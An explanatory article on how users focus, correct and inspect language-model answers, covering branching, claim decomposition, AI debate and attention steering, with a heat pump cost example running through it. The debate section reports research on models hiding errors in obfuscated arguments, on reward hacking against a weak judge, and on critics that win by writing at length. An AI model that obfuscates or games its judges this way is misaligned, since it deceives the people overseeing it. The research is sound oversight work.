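# User Control over Language Model Generation: Focusing a Discussion, Correcting Reasoning and Seeing Why an Answer Was Given

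## What a user can see and change in a generated answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Such models underlie chat products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to ask questions, weigh up purchases and check documents. User control over generation covers the ways a person can keep the model to a single point in a particular answer, change a step in its reasoning, or find out why it answered as it did. A user can do some of this by typing a sentence, but some methods require access to numbers inside the model, which commercial providers generally don't share.

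### How a model writes an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for its model Claude. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens available to it, typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

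The model produces one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds that token to the text before the next step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy case in which a customer-service model has received the words "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: looking up the order (64%), escalating the case (20%), asking for clarification (14%) and denying the request (2%). A rule that always picks the most probable token would look up the order every time. Most language models instead pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so more than a third of runs in this case would start with a different action.

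Since each chosen token becomes part of the text for the next step, a small early difference can grow into a different answer. An answer that changes after a user's correction might therefore have changed without it, and only repeated runs can show whether the correction had an effect. Users often cannot switch the randomness off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, the company's current models accept only the default value of temperature, the setting that controls how random token selection is.

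Context is all the text a model conditions on when it writes the next token, including instructions, the question, attached documents and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows* explicitly includes the response. So if the model writes a wrong number, that number becomes part of the context, along with the numbers the user supplied.

Many current models write in two stages, first a reasoning trace and then the answer. The reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes each token of the trace as depending on the user's input and the trace so far, and each token of the answer as depending on the input, the whole trace and the answer so far. A trace can be much longer than the answer. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI gives a range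 from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. It also notes that some of its models write visible text between stretches of reasoning, so the two stages are not always cleanly separated. The user may see none of the raw reasoning, meaning the trace exactly as the model wrote it. Commercial products commonly show a reasoning summary instead, which is a shorter text about the trace, usually written by another model.

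Attention is the operation that weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, one attention calculation at the final word, "please", puts 44% of the weight on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on "please" itself, so the result draws on all three words. A real model repeats this operation many times across dozens of successive layers.

At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. They vary with the surrounding text. Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same numbers in a sentence about a river and in one about depositing money, but ends with very different ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the activations at the last position, so someone who alters those activations can change what the model writes without editing the text.

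### A running example

Suppose a user with gas heating asks whether a heat pump would save money. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat into a house from the air or ground outside, so it delivers more energy as heat than it uses as electricity. The model writes a six-step trace. The right-hand column shows the same steps with the price the user actually pays for electricity.

| Step | What the model writes | With the true price |
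|---|---|---|
| 1 | The house needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year | 12,000 kWh |
| 2 | The pump delivers 3 units of heat per unit of electricity, so it uses 4,000 kWh | 4,000 kWh |
| 3 | Electricity costs 0.20 per kWh | 0.30 per kWh |
| 4 | Running the pump costs 800 a year | 1,200 a year |
| 5 | Heating with gas costs 900 a year | 900 a year |
| 6 | The pump saves 100 a year | The pump loses 300 a year |

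Only step 3 contains a mistake, and it reverses the conclusion. Steps 4 and 6 are correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so a user who checks only the arithmetic will find no mistake. The error doesn't have to be large to reverse the conclusion, because the two systems cost the same when electricity is 0.225 per kWh, and gas is cheaper at any higher price. The user may see only a one-sentence answer that the pump saves 100 a year, without the price of electricity.

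### What the user may want

A user may want the model to stay on one claim and give it more weight than the rest. For example, a user asking about heat pumps may be trying to settle whether 0.20 is the right price, while the model goes on to discuss grants, noise and carbon emissions, all of it possibly true.

A user who asks for a step to be corrected knows or suspects that a particular statement is false, and wants the model to redo whatever depends on it and leave the rest alone. In the example, a good correction changes step 3, recomputes steps 4 and 6, and keeps steps 1, 2 and 5. A model that also revises its estimate of the house's heat demand has done something the user did not ask for, even if the final figure improves.

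The third want, learning why the model gave an answer, is harder to define because "why" has several meanings. The user may be asking which step determined the conclusion, which document or training text supplied the figure of 0.20, or what computation inside the model produced it. Researchers use "attribution" to mean estimating which inputs, training texts or internal parts contributed to an output. A user can look for the decisive step by reading the trace, but this works only to the extent that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what really produced the answer.

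A tool can meet one of these needs without meeting another. Showing the user that 0.20 came from an old web page explains the error but doesn't correct the answer. If the user types in 0.30, the answer may be corrected, but the user won't know where 0.20 came from, and it could reappear in the next conversation.

Evidence from small groups suggests that people want to look at a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed reasoning traces "sometimes" or "often". The study chose experienced users because mainstream products often hide the intermediate steps and ordinary users have no settled way of inspecting them, so the figure is a poor guide to the general public. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), participants tried Hippo, a prototype that displays the reasoning as a tree and lets the user intervene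 in it. Most wanted to double-check the reasoning when asking for advice about their own lives. One thought it impractical to read so much every time, and another found that repeated requests for confirmation made the model look less competent. Demand for control seems to depend on what is at stake in the question, and using that control takes time and attention even when it works.

### Where the user can act

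A user can change the input text, the text that the model is generating, or the model's activations. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit from IBM Research, divides methods more finely, by whether they alter the prompt, the model's weights, its internal state or the way it selects output. Weights are the learned numbers that stay fixed from one question to the next. Changing them also changes the model for every later question, which a person who doubts one answer about heating probably doesn't want.

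Any user can change or add to the input text. The user can put the electricity price in the original question, attach a bill, or reply to the finished answer with the correct figure. After a reply, the model writes its second answer with the first one still in the context. Whether the earlier reasoning is also there depends on the product. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave the reasoning of previous turns out of the context by default, while the GPT-5.6 models carry it forward where it is available. Starting a new conversation removes the old error from the context, along with whatever was good in the first attempt.

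A user can change the text being generated by inserting or rewriting words in the trace or the answer, then letting the model continue. The Thinking Intervention paper gives a simple example in which the model is asked to list five famous mothers in a data format called JSON. The researchers started the trace with a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that it should produce the list in that format. The model then continued as though it had written the sentence itself. In the heat pump example, the user would replace 0.20 with 0.30 in step 3 and delete the old steps 4 to 6. If those steps stay, the context contains both the new price and the old cost of 800, and the model may repeat the conclusion that the pump saves 100.

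How much of a model's reasoning users can see and change depends on the kind of model. Barolo distinguishes proprietary models, which companies run on their own machines, from open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, whose parameters anyone can download. With an open-weight model on their own hardware, users can read the raw reasoning, cut it at any token and write in a replacement. Thinking Intervention uses open models for its main tests, namely versions of DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The large commercial services do not allow this kind of edit. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning and accepts no changes to it, and for its current models it also rejects requests in which the user has written the opening words of the answer. OpenAI also hides the reasoning of its hosted models, but its open-weight gpt-oss models give access to it, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain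 of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains.

Commercial users have one way to intervene while a response is still running. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a feature of the GPT-6 models that lets a user send a new message before the response has finished. The service queues the message, completes the item it is working on, and then normally starts a new response that takes the message into account. It does not rewrite output that it has already sent. The user can therefore only add to the input text, and a price of 0.20 that the model has already written stays in place.

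Changing activations requires an open-weight model or a provider willing to build the control into its service. The usual method takes a direction, which is a list of numbers that corresponds to some behavior, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that the person doing this chooses the direction, its strength, the layer and the tokens to which it applies. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports shifting behavior this way in Llama and Qwen models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Attention weights are also intermediate values that exist only while the model is running, and changing them requires the same access.

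Editing activations is an awkward way to correct a price. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate the method on flattery, using a Llama 2 model and a question in which a researcher stated her opinions and asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. The unmodified model cited her profile and agreed. After the toolkit subtracted a direction for flattery at the fifteenth layer, the model gave a more balanced reply that took no side. Such a broad tendency could matter to a user who starts by saying they have already decided to buy a heat pump. Replacing 0.20 with 0.30 is a much narrower change, which is more naturally made in the text.

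How a user can investigate an answer depends on what they can access. A user of any product can ask for the source of the price and check it against a document in the context. Inspecting activations requires an open-weight model. Searching for the origin of the figure in the training texts requires the training data, which companies often keep private even when they publish a model's weights. Barolo reserves the term open-source for the few models whose makers also release the data, such as OLMo 2 from the research institute AI2.

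### What "steering" means

Writers on this subject use "steering" in several senses. Miehling and colleagues apply it to any "lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior", which includes ordinary prompting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it only for changing activations while the model runs. Anthropic's documentation describes steering how deeply a model thinks, which means setting how much work goes into a response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses "steerability" for how far a model can adapt along some dimension, such as a user's preferences, and includes methods that retrain the model.

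*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompts and changes to activations as two forms of steering, and reports that the activation methods often do worse than prompting. A reader who knows only one meaning of "steering" could take this as a finding about all attempts to control a model, or could miss the comparison.

From here on, the word "steering" always comes with a qualifier. Attention steering means changing a model's attention so that text the user marks counts for more. Activation steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behavior. Mid-turn steering means sending a new instruction while the model is still responding.

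## Narrowing a discussion to one claim

A user who wants to discuss only the price of electricity needs a separate statement of that price. A long answer may give the price only within a sentence about something else, or omit it. Researchers who check the accuracy of generated text have the same problem, and often solve it by having a language model rewrite the answer as a list of short claims.

### Splitting an answer into claims

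*DecMetrics* (2025) splits claims using a prompt written in ordinary text, with instructions to leave a simple claim alone and break up a complex one. In its example, a sentence about a performer called Ash becomes four claims: she is known for comic timing, she is known for playing a wide range of characters, the range includes quirky roles, and it includes serious ones. A reader can then dispute any one of these claims while accepting the other three.

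Each claim must also make sense on its own, so *FactReasoner* (2025) instructs the model to replace pronouns with names. It also instructs the model not to correct anything, because a model that changed 0.20 to 0.30 while splitting the text would hide the error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) divides the work into stages. The model picks out a statement that someone could verify, rewrites it to stand alone, works out how its parts are related, and then splits it. A separate prompt has the model check the result using only the user's question, the sentence, the text around it and the proposed claims. Opinions need their own rule. *TriQua* (2026) turns a report that critics found a film thrilling into the claim that critics viewed it positively, which someone can check.

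In the heat pump example, the claim "electricity costs 0.20 per kWh" does not stand alone, because prices differ between suppliers and change over time. The claim "this household pays 0.20 per kWh" does stand alone, and the user can check it against the bill. Splitting a text can only produce claims that the text contains, so a user who has received only a one-sentence answer must first ask for the calculation.

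A model can also split a statement too finely. One prompt in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) divides "Bateman has directed two short films" into three claims, one of which is "Films are short". That claim is no longer about Bateman, and it is false. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites research in which splitting too finely sometimes harmed fact-checking, but it also describes systems that benefited from splitting. One of these, SAFE, searches Google for each claim and rates it separately.

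The separate verdicts then have to be combined. *CLATTER* (2025) counts a claim as supported only if the source document supports every part of it. Applied to the whole heat pump answer, this strict rule would reject it for the wrong price, but also for a wrong remark about noise that doesn't affect the saving. A plain list of claims doesn't show which ones the conclusion depends on.

### Selecting a passage or starting a branch

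A user who already knows which sentence to question can mark it. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CanvasConvo, in which selecting text opens a toolbar with commands such as "rephrase" and "critique". The user previews the new text before accepting it. Such a tool has to send the model the passage and an instruction, and its designer decides how much of the conversation to include. The model can't recompute the saving if it receives only the sentence about the price, but it may bring up grants and noise again if it receives the whole conversation.

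Before building the tool, the researchers interviewed eight experienced users. Six were frustrated that they had to either accept an answer or regenerate all of it. One had asked to change the third paragraph of an essay and received a different essay. The same person wondered how anyone could know that a selection tool changed only the selected text. A preview helps with that, but it doesn't solve the opposite problem, in which the tool corrects the price and leaves the later steps out of date.

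Branching copies the conversation up to a chosen message and continues it separately. The model receives only the copied messages and whatever the user adds in the branch. To keep the wrong price out of the branch, the user can start it from their original question instead of after the finished answer, which contains that price.

Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, measured the effect of keeping side discussions out of the context. They wrote 30 programming scenarios, each with five or six turns about a problem, nine turns about three unrelated topics, and a final question about the original problem. At the final question, the model received an average of 31 messages in an ordinary chat and 13 when the side topics had their own branches. Another session of the same model graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which setup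 had produced them.

| Criterion | Ordinary chat | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 8.70 | 9.10 |
| Use of relevant context | 7.37 | 7.87 |
| Accuracy | 9.03 | 9.07 |

In one scenario, a small team wanted to tidy up a 600-line file. The ordinary chat's answer also discussed moving to another database, one of the side topics. Branching kept the model on the subject, but the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The study used deliberately distracting side topics and a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and it involved no human users. The benefit may well be smaller with current models in everyday use.

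People can also lose track of what a branch contains. One participant in a five-day trial of CanvasConvo said, "I didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." A user who is unsure whether the branch still contains 0.20 can't tell what the branch's answer means. The trial's 24 participants created 79 branches, and 83% said they felt in control of the conversation, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether branching was the reason.

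A result from a branch also doesn't return to the main conversation automatically. In Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari's system, the user can copy chosen messages from a branch into another conversation. *Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA, a tool mainly for researchers. Its users can change earlier turns to see how the answer changes, and the tool draws a tree showing which reasoning steps depend on which.

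### Criticality: claims with evidence attached

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) connects claims to the conclusion by generating the reasoning in parts, each used to generate the next. The parts come from the Paul-Elder framework, a scheme for teaching critical thinking. The user supplies a question and a report. The system writes out the purpose, key questions, assumptions, perspectives and concepts, then a table comparing the options, and finally inferences and implications. The user can edit each part before the system writes the next one. This text is produced for the user to work on and is separate from the model's raw reasoning.

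For each assumption, perspective, inference and implication, Criticality searches the report for relevant passages. It rates each passage on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction, and the user can click through to read it. The system switches off claims that the report contradicts or does not sufficiently support. The model receives only the claims that are still switched on when it writes the next part.

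The user can overrule these choices. In the paper's illustration, a student planning a career finds that the system has switched off an assumption about how fast people can master technical skills. He switches it back on because he thinks it should reflect his own situation, regardless of the report's findings about people in general. In the heat pump example, an uploaded bill showing 0.30 would contradict the assumed price, so the system should switch that assumption off before calculating a running cost. If the user instead uploaded an old web page listing 0.20, the system would mark the wrong price as well-supported.

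Chang and colleagues compared Criticality with ChatGPT 5 Pro in a within-subjects study. Thirteen people completed two decision tasks based on documents, one with each tool, and wrote a rationale for each decision. Raters who did not know which tool a participant had used gave higher marks to the rationales written with Criticality. Participants often preferred Criticality, and they could redirect and repair the reasoning while it was in progress.

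The paper presents these results as qualitative insights from a small group of 13 people. Criticality also differs from ChatGPT in several ways, including the evidence links, the comparison table and a set of automatic quality ratings, so the study can't show which ones helped. The study measured the quality of people's rationales, but a persuasive rationale for buying a heat pump could still be based on a price of 0.20.

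### Debate between two models

With all these tools, the user has to notice which claim deserves attention, whereas in debate a second model does this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each model for winning, and afterwards the model can answer questions without a debate.

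The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the judge does not need to see every argument. Each statement is a reply to the one before it, so the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches something the judge can check. Suppose model A's output is that the heat pump saves 100 a year and model B's is that it loses 300.

| Disputed figure | Model A | Model B | What both accept |
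|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the year | Saves 100 | Loses 300 | Gas heating costs 900 |
| Cost of running the pump | 800 | 1,200 | The pump uses 4,000 kWh |
| Price of electricity per kWh | 0.20 | 0.30 | The bill will settle it |

The judge reads the bill and model B wins. The judge has not checked the house's heat demand or the pump's efficiency, and relies on model B to have challenged those figures if they were wrong. This works only if model B has a reason to dispute the price. If neither model has the bill, both may use 0.20, and the debate will never reach the price.

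Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how quickly a debate can narrow. Model A gives the number of primes up to some large number and the number in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Model B picks a half with a wrong count, model A divides it the same way, and they repeat this until one number is left. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has to check some addition and subtraction and test whether the last number is prime.

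The paper makes the same point with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H(q, x) be a time-limited judge's verdict on question q and statement x. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1", a class known as NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1". More turns extend this pattern. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The proof assumes that both models play perfectly, however much computation that takes. The paper presents the result as an analogy and not as something to expect from real systems.

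### How well debate works

The best recent evidence with human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 participants. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

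Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Debate helped, but many judges still chose the wrong answer, and guessing would be right half the time. In consultancy, the comparison, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges did better than either, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

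The researchers also tested whether correcting one claim helped people with related ones. Accuracy on a related question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is not good evidence of transfer.

Results with weaker models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing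 wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the objections instead of summarizing them.

Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This suggests that working through a long series of sub-claims is often unnecessary, at least when the judge can see the whole problem. A user might get much of the benefit by asking another model for one objection and checking it.

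*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two models search together for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, instead of competing to win a debate. Either model may adopt the other's answer. On sets of expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Some of the gain may come from the models correcting each other before the judge decides. The method also assumes that both models are broadly honest, so it offers no special protection against one that is trying to mislead.

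In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate for its original purpose, training. They trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model increasingly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic also reviewed the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer texts.

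### Arguments with no visible flaw

The main objection to debate is that a false argument can be spread over so many difficult steps that nobody can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and notes that it arose without prompting in experiments Barnes reported in 2020. The problem threatens any attempt to use debate as proof of safety. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) depends on four claims, one of which is that a system that does well in debates is mostly honest.

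Suppose model A replaces its six steps with a separate calculation for each of the 8,760 hours in a year, using estimates of temperature, efficiency and price. The claimed saving of 100 differs from the true result by 400, an average of less than 0.05 an hour. Model B may be sure that the total is wrong but lack the data to identify the hours responsible. Dividing the year in half doesn't help if model B can't tell which half contains the error, and the judge is left with an argument that nobody has refuted.

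Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest model can win with a limited amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. However, the models have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge, so these debates lose the main advantage of narrowing, which is that most of the argument can stay unwritten.

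Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) change model B's task. Model A still divides its argument into sub-claims, but model B only gives each one a probability of being true. Model A must then choose a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. In the hourly calculation, model B can give the estimates low probabilities without finding a wrong hour. Model A loses if it can't show that any of those probabilities is mistaken. They prove that an honest model B wins on average, using about as much computation as its opponent.

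This protection also causes some correct arguments to be rejected. If a conclusion needs 100 independent sub-claims to be true and each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of only about 37%. A correct argument is sure to win only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. The paper's first definition of stability led to an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theorem also assumes near-optimal play, and Kenton and colleagues' trouble with long critiques suggests that trained models may find other ways to win.

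Someone using an ordinary chat product usually has one model and no opponent to challenge it, so the user must both find the doubtful claim and check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes this situation as a series of rounds in which a person checks a model's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Both rates should be low for reading a price off a bill, but they would be much higher for judging an estimate of a heat pump's efficiency on a particular winter night. The user therefore has good reason to ask for the six-step calculation instead of the hourly one.

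## Making a model give more weight to marked text

A branch changes which text the model receives, but a user may want to keep everything in the context and have the model give one sentence more weight. Suppose the context for the heat pump question contains several web pages, a long tariff document and the user's bill, and the user highlights the line of the bill that gives the price as 0.30 per kWh. The software can mark that line with extra characters in the text, or it can use attention steering.

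### Marking with words and symbols

The simplest way to emphasize a sentence is to repeat it, or to put asterisks or tags around it. This works with any chat product. Researchers call adding these symbols "marked prompting" and often use it as a baseline.

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, tested asterisks, quotation marks and two kinds of tag on questions about short passages. The choice of mark made a large difference. On one dataset, the model GPT-J answered 33.3% of questions correctly when the question came before an unmarked passage. Putting tags containing the word "emphasize" around the passage raised this to 69.0%, but asterisks lowered it to 26.9%. Even without marks, putting the passage before the question raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9%.

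These models date from 2019 to 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about current chat products. But they show that a mark that seems obvious to a person can make a model's answers worse.

### Focus vectors

*Controlling the Focus of Pretrained Language Generation Models* (Ji, Glass and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to build highlighting into the model. The researchers trained a few extra lists of numbers, called focus vectors, for each of two models, a dialogue model and a news summarizer. At every layer of the part that reads the input, one pair of vectors rescales and shifts the activations of highlighted sentences, and another pair does the same for the rest. The original model stays unchanged.

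Training required highlighted examples, which the datasets lacked, so the researchers blanked out each sentence in turn and measured how much less probable the reference answer became. They labeled the sentences with the largest effect as highlights. On news articles that people had highlighted, focus vectors raised a score for word overlap with the reference summary from 43.5 to 45.9. Adding a constant to the attention scores of the highlighted text raised the overlap score only to 44.0, but the two methods did about equally well on dialogue.

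Ji and colleagues also compared the model's attention with people's highlights. The sentence that received the most attention matched the highlights only 29% of the time in dialogue and 40% in news, while the blanking test matched them more than 60% of the time in both. Ji and colleagues concluded that changing attention might not be the best way to control what a model writes, but most later work has used that method.

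### PASTA

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). PASTA changes a model's attention while the model runs, without changing its learned weights.

Each layer of a model performs several attention calculations side by side, and each of these is called a head. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position i with the key of each token j up to that point, which gives a score:

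score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the lists. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which produces positive weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A token's key therefore affects how much weight it gets, and its value determines what it contributes.

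PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a small factor α, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

- marked token: A′(i, j) = A(i, j) / C(i)
- unmarked token: A′(i, j) = α · A(i, j) / C(i)
- C(i) = total weight of marked tokens + α · total weight of unmarked tokens

Suppose the marked line of the bill receives 0.10 of the attention in one head and everything else receives 0.90. Multiplying 0.90 by α = 0.01, the value used in the paper, reduces it to 0.009. The marked share becomes 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009), or about 0.92. Multiplication preserves the proportions within the marked text, so if "0.30" had twice the weight of "kWh" before, it still does.

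PASTA makes this change only in selected heads. To choose them, the researchers steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and ranked the heads for each task by how well the model did. They kept the heads that ranked near the top for every task. For LLaMA-7B, taking the top 300, 400 or 500 heads per task left 25, 53 or 86 heads in common. Each model needs to be profiled only once.

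The four test tasks were writing an answer in JSON format, replacing "he" and "she" with "they", naming a person's occupation from a biography, and answering a question using a new fact that contradicted an old one. The researchers marked the instruction in the first two tasks, the biography's opening sentence in the third, and the new fact in the fourth. LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3% with an ordinary prompt, 49.4% with asterisks around the marked text, and 73.5% with three worked examples in the prompt. PASTA averaged 85.9% with heads chosen using only the other tasks, and 95.5% when the tested task was included. The 85.9% figure is more relevant to a person with a single question about heating, who doesn't have a thousand labeled examples for choosing heads.

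Venkateswaran and Contractor's *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) introduced SpotLight, a method that needs no profiling. It acts on all heads, but only where the marked text's share of attention is below a target, normally 0.10. If the share is 0.02, SpotLight multiplies the marked weights by 5 before rescaling, which raises the share to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), or about 0.09. In the earlier example, the bill's share is already 0.10, so SpotLight would leave it unchanged, whereas PASTA would raise it to 0.92.

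In one test, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts, and the researchers marked those facts. Qwen2.5 7B gave exactly the right answer 52% of the time without steering, 50% with PASTA and 58% with SpotLight. For the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 61%, 63% and 63%.

### The cost of changing attention weights

For a text of 4,362 tokens, the full table of attention weights in a single head has about 19 million entries. Modern software avoids storing it. The widely used FlashAttention method works through the table in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to the output, and discards the block. PASTA edits the weights after softmax, so it needs the whole table in memory. SpotLight also conflicts with FlashAttention, because it has to measure the marked text's current share of attention before calculating what to change.

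*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict with a method called SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which changes the keys instead. The scores depend on the keys, so a suitable change to a marked token's key raises that token's weight without storing the table.

### How SEKA finds its directions

To build SEKA, the researchers had to find which changes to a key make a token more relevant to the model. They had GPT-4o write pairs of unrelated sentences with a question about each. One sentence reads "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." They ran the model on this sentence by itself, after a question about what the manager allocates, and after a question about a climate model, and each time recorded the keys for the word "capital", which answers only the first question. In some heads, the keys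 shifted in a consistent direction when the question was relevant.

For each head, the researchers multiply the keys from the sentence alone by the keys from the relevant case and average the products. The result is a table showing which features of the keys vary together. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, breaks this table into directions and ranks them by strength. SEKA keeps the strongest ones. In its simplest form, it then edits the key k of each marked token as follows:

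k′ = k + g · Pk

The edit multiplies Pk, the part of the key that lies along the chosen directions, by 1 + g, where g sets the strength, and leaves the rest of the key unchanged. The full method adds a second term, with its own strength, for the directions least associated with relevance. It edits only heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions, which are mostly in the middle and later layers.

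Suppose the tokens on the bill have a score of 3, of which 2 comes from the chosen directions. With g = 0.5, the score rises to 4. This multiplies their weight by e, about 2.7, before softmax rescales the weights, so their share of the attention rises from 0.10 to about 0.23. The boost depends on the query as well as the key, so the same highlight can have a large effect at one point in the answer and almost none at another.

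SEKA's best settings differ between tasks, so it needs tuning for each one. The adaptive version, AdaSEKA, reduces this tuning by storing four sets of directions, called experts. One comes from the invented sentences and the others from three existing datasets. For each prompt, AdaSEKA measures how closely the last token's query aligns with each expert's five strongest directions, then blends the experts in proportion to that alignment. A question about a changed fact should draw more on the expert built from changed facts than on the one built from biographies.

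### Results against PASTA

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The scores are percentages. Li and colleagues measured time and memory separately, on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. The memory figures are for ten prompts processed at once.

| Method | Uses the new fact | Names the occupation | Changes pronouns | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
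| No marking | 39.0 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 0.55 | 27.6 |
| Asterisks | 56.2 | 80.6 | 98.1 | not measured | not measured |
| PASTA | 92.7 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 1.58 | 50.8 |
| SEKA | 99.1 | 88.7 | 98.6 | 0.58 | 27.7 |
| AdaSEKA | 99.0 | 88.5 | 99.7 | 0.82 | 43.2 |

SEKA's main advantage over PASTA is efficiency. It adds 0.03 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.03 for PASTA, and uses almost no extra memory. Its lead in accuracy is less consistent. PASTA did better at naming occupations with Gemma 3 12B, and plain asterisks slightly outperformed SEKA on that task with Qwen3-14B. AdaSEKA also has an advantage on the first two tasks in the table, because two of its four experts come from training examples for those tasks.

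Li and colleagues also gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models tend to miss answers in the middle of a long text. Marking roughly the middle two-thirds of the passages improved results for answers in the middle, but marking all 30 did not, and sometimes made the problem slightly worse. Highlighting works by making some text stand out from the rest, so a user gains little by marking the whole bill, the tariff document and the web pages.

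*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refines SEKA. Some of SEKA's directions are strong whether or not the question is relevant. PRISM-Δ subtracts the irrelevant case from the relevant one before looking for directions, so whatever the two share cancels out. An optional version edits the values as well as the keys. Qwen3-4B named 92.4% of occupations correctly with PRISM-Δ and 90.9% with SEKA.

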